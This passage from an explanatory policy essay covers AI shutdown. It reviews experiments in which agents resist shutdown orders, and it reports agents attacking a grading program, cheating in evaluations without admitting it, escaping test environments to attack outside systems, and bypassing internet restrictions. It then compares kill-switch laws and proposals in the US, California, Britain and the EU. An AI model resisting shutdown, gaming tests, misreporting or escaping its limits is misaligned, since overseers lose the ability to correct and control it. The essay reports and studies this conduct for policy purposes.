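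The agents appear to have been motivated more by finishing the task than by surviving. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents. Perez also cites a report that month from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably admitted it. This is another reason to be cautious about the explanations agents give.

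The incident is most informative about whether a developer would notice that its agents need to be shut down. An off switch was of little use to OpenAI while it didn't know that its own agents were responsible. The agents were also acting together, so stopping one would have left hundreds of others running.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations call for different remedies. If agents doubt the order, engineers can give them a way to verify it. If they are trying to finish the task, clearer instructions and training may be enough. Neither remedy would be reliable against an agent that wanted to survive. Researchers would also expect different results under each explanation when they change the test.

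| Change to the test | Drive to survive | Finishing the task | Doubt about the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Still resists | Stops | Still resists |
| The agent confirms that the order is genuine | Still resists | Still resists | Stops |
| Shutdown means deletion, not a pause | Resists more | No change | No change |

When DeepMind asked for shutdown after the task was finished, all three models complied every time. This is good evidence that the unfinished task caused the resistance in that experiment. Changing shutdown to deletion made no difference. But the instructions had put shutdown above everything else, so a weak tendency toward self-preservation could have gone unnoticed.

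In *ShutdownMod*, agents that had confirmed an order were much more likely to obey it, so doubt explains a good deal of the disobedience there. It doesn't explain all of it, because even after confirmation Qwen failed to comply in 5.4% of cases on SWE-chat, the highest such rate for any model in any of the three settings. Some of those replies were probably the mistaken postponements, and in others Qwen put the task first.

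In a better test for a drive to survive, the agent would have finished its task, confirmed that the shutdown order was genuine, and learned that shutdown meant permanent deletion. It would have an easy way to avoid shutdown and no instruction about whether the task or the order took priority. If it still resisted, wanting to finish the task and doubting the order would both be poor explanations. Anthropic's version with no assigned goal comes closest, but the models had reason to suspect the setup, and some did.

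Full compliance in such a test would be harder to interpret. An agent that wanted to survive and recognised the test might stop on request so that its developers would release it. Agents are less likely to recognise a test built from recorded work. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the chance that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged 95% for SWE-bench and 98% for Terminal-Bench, but 79% for SWE-chat, about the same as the 81% for transcripts of genuine use. The models under test might still have detected signs of a test that the two judging models missed.

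## Off switches in law and company practice

Most leading AI systems run on computers that their developers own or rent, so a government that wanted to stop one would usually have to make a company do it. A law could require the company to be able to shut its system down, and could also let an official order the shutdown. If the law has only the first provision, the company still decides whether to shut the system down.

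### California's first attempt

The California Legislature's 2024 bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, developers would have needed to be able to shut down only models "they themselves control", so the requirement would not have covered copies that other people downloaded.

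That assurance was meant for people who publish or use downloadable models, but the limit it describes also applies to every later proposal. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, he called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents. He changed his mind about the kill switch in September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked outside systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety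 plans* (2026) reports that he gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend how California could require a kill switch.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a federal bill, would create both the duty and the power to give orders. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. These are its main limits:

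| Part of the bill | What it covers |
|---|---|
| System | One that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop |
| Company | One that offers the system to others, for example as an online service, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Incident | Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down; a system that hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; a system that pursues a goal nobody intended; or unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage |
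| Exclusions | Anything that happens in structured testing, and systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use |
| Fines | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders |

The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

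If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to keep the weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then check this and report to Congress.

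A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill doesn't specify when an order would end.

The fines would work better against small companies than large ones. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it would lose money by defying an order and being fined $20 million a day. A company that earned $100 million a day from its system would lose less by paying the fine than by shutting down. But the department could ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

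### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The breach is one of the sponsors' main reasons for the bill. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that they introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems the breach caused, but the bill's text makes this doubtful.

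OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities, and the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing".

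The test also involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill applies to a company only if it offers the system to others and has already earned $500 million from it, and an unreleased model has earned nothing. Read literally, the revenue rule also exempts new products. A model released in March could earn billions by December and still be exempt until January. Each year the department would have to update its definitions of the companies and systems covered, so it could close this gap. The bill does not let it change the definition of an incident, which contains the exclusion for testing.

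Excluding tests makes sense because testers have to provoke bad behaviour to find it, and a company would test less if every alarming result could bring an emergency order. But this doesn't justify excluding an attack on another company's computers. The bill would be clearer if it excluded only behaviour that stayed inside the test.

Even a clearer bill would not have helped at first, because the department would not have known which company to send an order to until OpenAI traced the attack to itself.

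The sponsors' other example is the June 2026 directive in which the Department of Commerce halted foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (discussed in Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Lieu's office says that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" because the models were so good at hacking. If that was the reason, the new emergency power might not have applied here either, because it requires an incident, and the bill does not count a dangerous ability that nobody has yet misused as one.

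The bill is not law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. They may find more support then, since the Democrats won both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Moran will also co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety, which already has more than two dozen members.

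Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also includes an emergency shutdown power. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi worried that its enforcement depends on a single official at the Department of Commerce. If that official did nothing, nobody else could act, because the bill would permanently override state laws. A sponsor has since been rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws.

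### California's second attempt

The report that Newsom had ordered, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November 2026. It proposes letting officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI model before it does any harm. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect immediately, without prior court review, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

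Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. If a model was dangerous only because its agents could reach the internet, for example, they might order the company to cut that connection but let the model keep answering questions. They would also have to lift the order once the immediate danger had passed, and the state's emergency office would then investigate.

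Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut their models down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This improves on the federal bill, which provides for an audit after an order but doesn't require a demonstration beforehand. A company that has never tried to stop a service running in several data centres may not know whether it can.

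California's plan also fits the Hugging Face breach better. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes independent testing through training, development and deployment, so oversight would cover unreleased models too. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. But the shutdown power is for companies that refuse to contain a system themselves, and OpenAI had not refused.

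Models already running on other people's servers are harder to shut down. If a developer has licensed a copy to another firm, the state might have to order that firm to stop running it, which would be difficult if the firm were in another country. Models with public weights would be even harder to stop.

The report only makes recommendations, so California cannot use these powers unless its legislature passes a law. Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on "real shutdown authority". Anthropic welcomed the report, but in a statement its chief global affairs officer singled out independent evaluation, not the shutdown power.

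### Why Britain said no

In May 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. They could have challenged an order in the High Court, and after an incident they would have had to reduce the risk before restarting. The exercises were a good idea because they would have revealed which services could not cope with a shutdown.

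In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, which the government rejected on the 11th. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government added that companies were responsible for making their products safe, and that any further measures would have to be proportionate.

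This is a good argument about models that run abroad. Britain could stop its own residents from using an American model, but the model would keep running. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found Parliament's decision understandable because he thinks one country's switch would do little without the companies that provide the models. Kelly (2026) adds in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology.

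The government's argument is much weaker for data centres in Britain, which British officials could physically turn off. A switch may be worth having even if it cannot stop every dangerous system. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI backed Sobel's amendment, argued that a country is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat on its own soil.

On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If ministers believe they can use British law to inspect a foreign company, it's not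 obvious why they think an emergency order would be pointless.

### The stop button in European law

The European Union's AI Act already requires a way to stop high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14, their makers must design them so that the person overseeing one can use a stop button, or something similar, to bring it to a halt in a safe state. The organisation using the system controls this button, so it is useful against a faulty recruitment program but gives a regulator no way to stop a model worldwide.

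An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duty until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce risks, protect the models from theft and attack, and report serious incidents. It doesn't mention a stop button. Regulators can't ask anyone to stop a system over an incident they never hear about, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds important limits even in the duty to report. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

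### Objections to a legal switch

Officials might misuse the power. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises President Trump's executive order on AI for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* notes that the administration blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's best models during a legal dispute with the company over military use of its AI. This doesn't show that the block was a punishment. But an official who could shut down a company's main product would have a powerful threat in any dispute with it, and the company could struggle to prove why an order was given.

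Supporters can reply that the American government already has this kind of power, as the June directive showed, and that a law with defined triggers and court review would be an improvement. Hendrix saw the directive as further evidence that companies and officials need more stable rules. This is a strong reply, but the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the export laws as they are, so an official who couldn't meet the Act's conditions could still try to use those laws instead.

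A switch could also attract attackers, since anyone who could trigger it could stop every business that used the model. In experiments, some models have readily obeyed false stop orders. Under both the federal bill and California's plan, an official would send a legal order to the company rather than press a button, and staff could check that the order was genuine before acting. The risk would be much greater with an automatic signal, such as the one proposed for chips. The company would need to protect its own shutdown controls in any case.

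Businesses most often object that a shutdown would harm services that depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports this objection to the federal bill. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, and that stopping them all because one agent misbehaves would do more damage than the agent. He would prefer companies to know exactly what each agent can access and to be able to revoke that access separately. He also argues that no shutdown power would have prevented the year's escapes from testing, which he attributes to configuration and monitoring errors.

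He is right that a switch doesn't prevent an escape, but it could shorten one. The proposals also allow for smaller steps than a total shutdown. The federal bill would have the department consider slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. It would also have the department weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. These provisions would help only if companies kept an earlier version ready and their customers had practised switching to it.

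The last common objection is that rivals abroad would not stop. Trump has cited competition with China as a reason to speed up AI development. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the federal bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", arguing that customers will trust developers who can stop their systems. That may be true, but it doesn't address the fear that the foreign system will be the more dangerous one. A better answer is that an emergency order would apply to a particular system that had already gone wrong or was about to, and keeping such a system running would be a poor way to compete. An American order would not protect anyone from a Chinese model, however, so governments would also need an agreement.

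### When the companies stopped by themselves

AI companies sometimes pause training or testing without being ordered to. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

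In September an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on its internet access during training. The company stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, and resume only when it was confident in new safeguards.

These pauses are good evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. Both companies gave up time in a very expensive race, though no law required them to. They also had the technical means to stop, at least on computers they controlled.

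But stopping a training run only delays future income, so it is easier than stopping a product that customers are using. The companies also acted after their agents had caused trouble in public, and they decided for themselves how long to pause. Their pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if the warning signs were private and its customers depended on the system. The June directive was a closer test because it affected models already in use, but it applied only to foreign users and Anthropic did not choose it.
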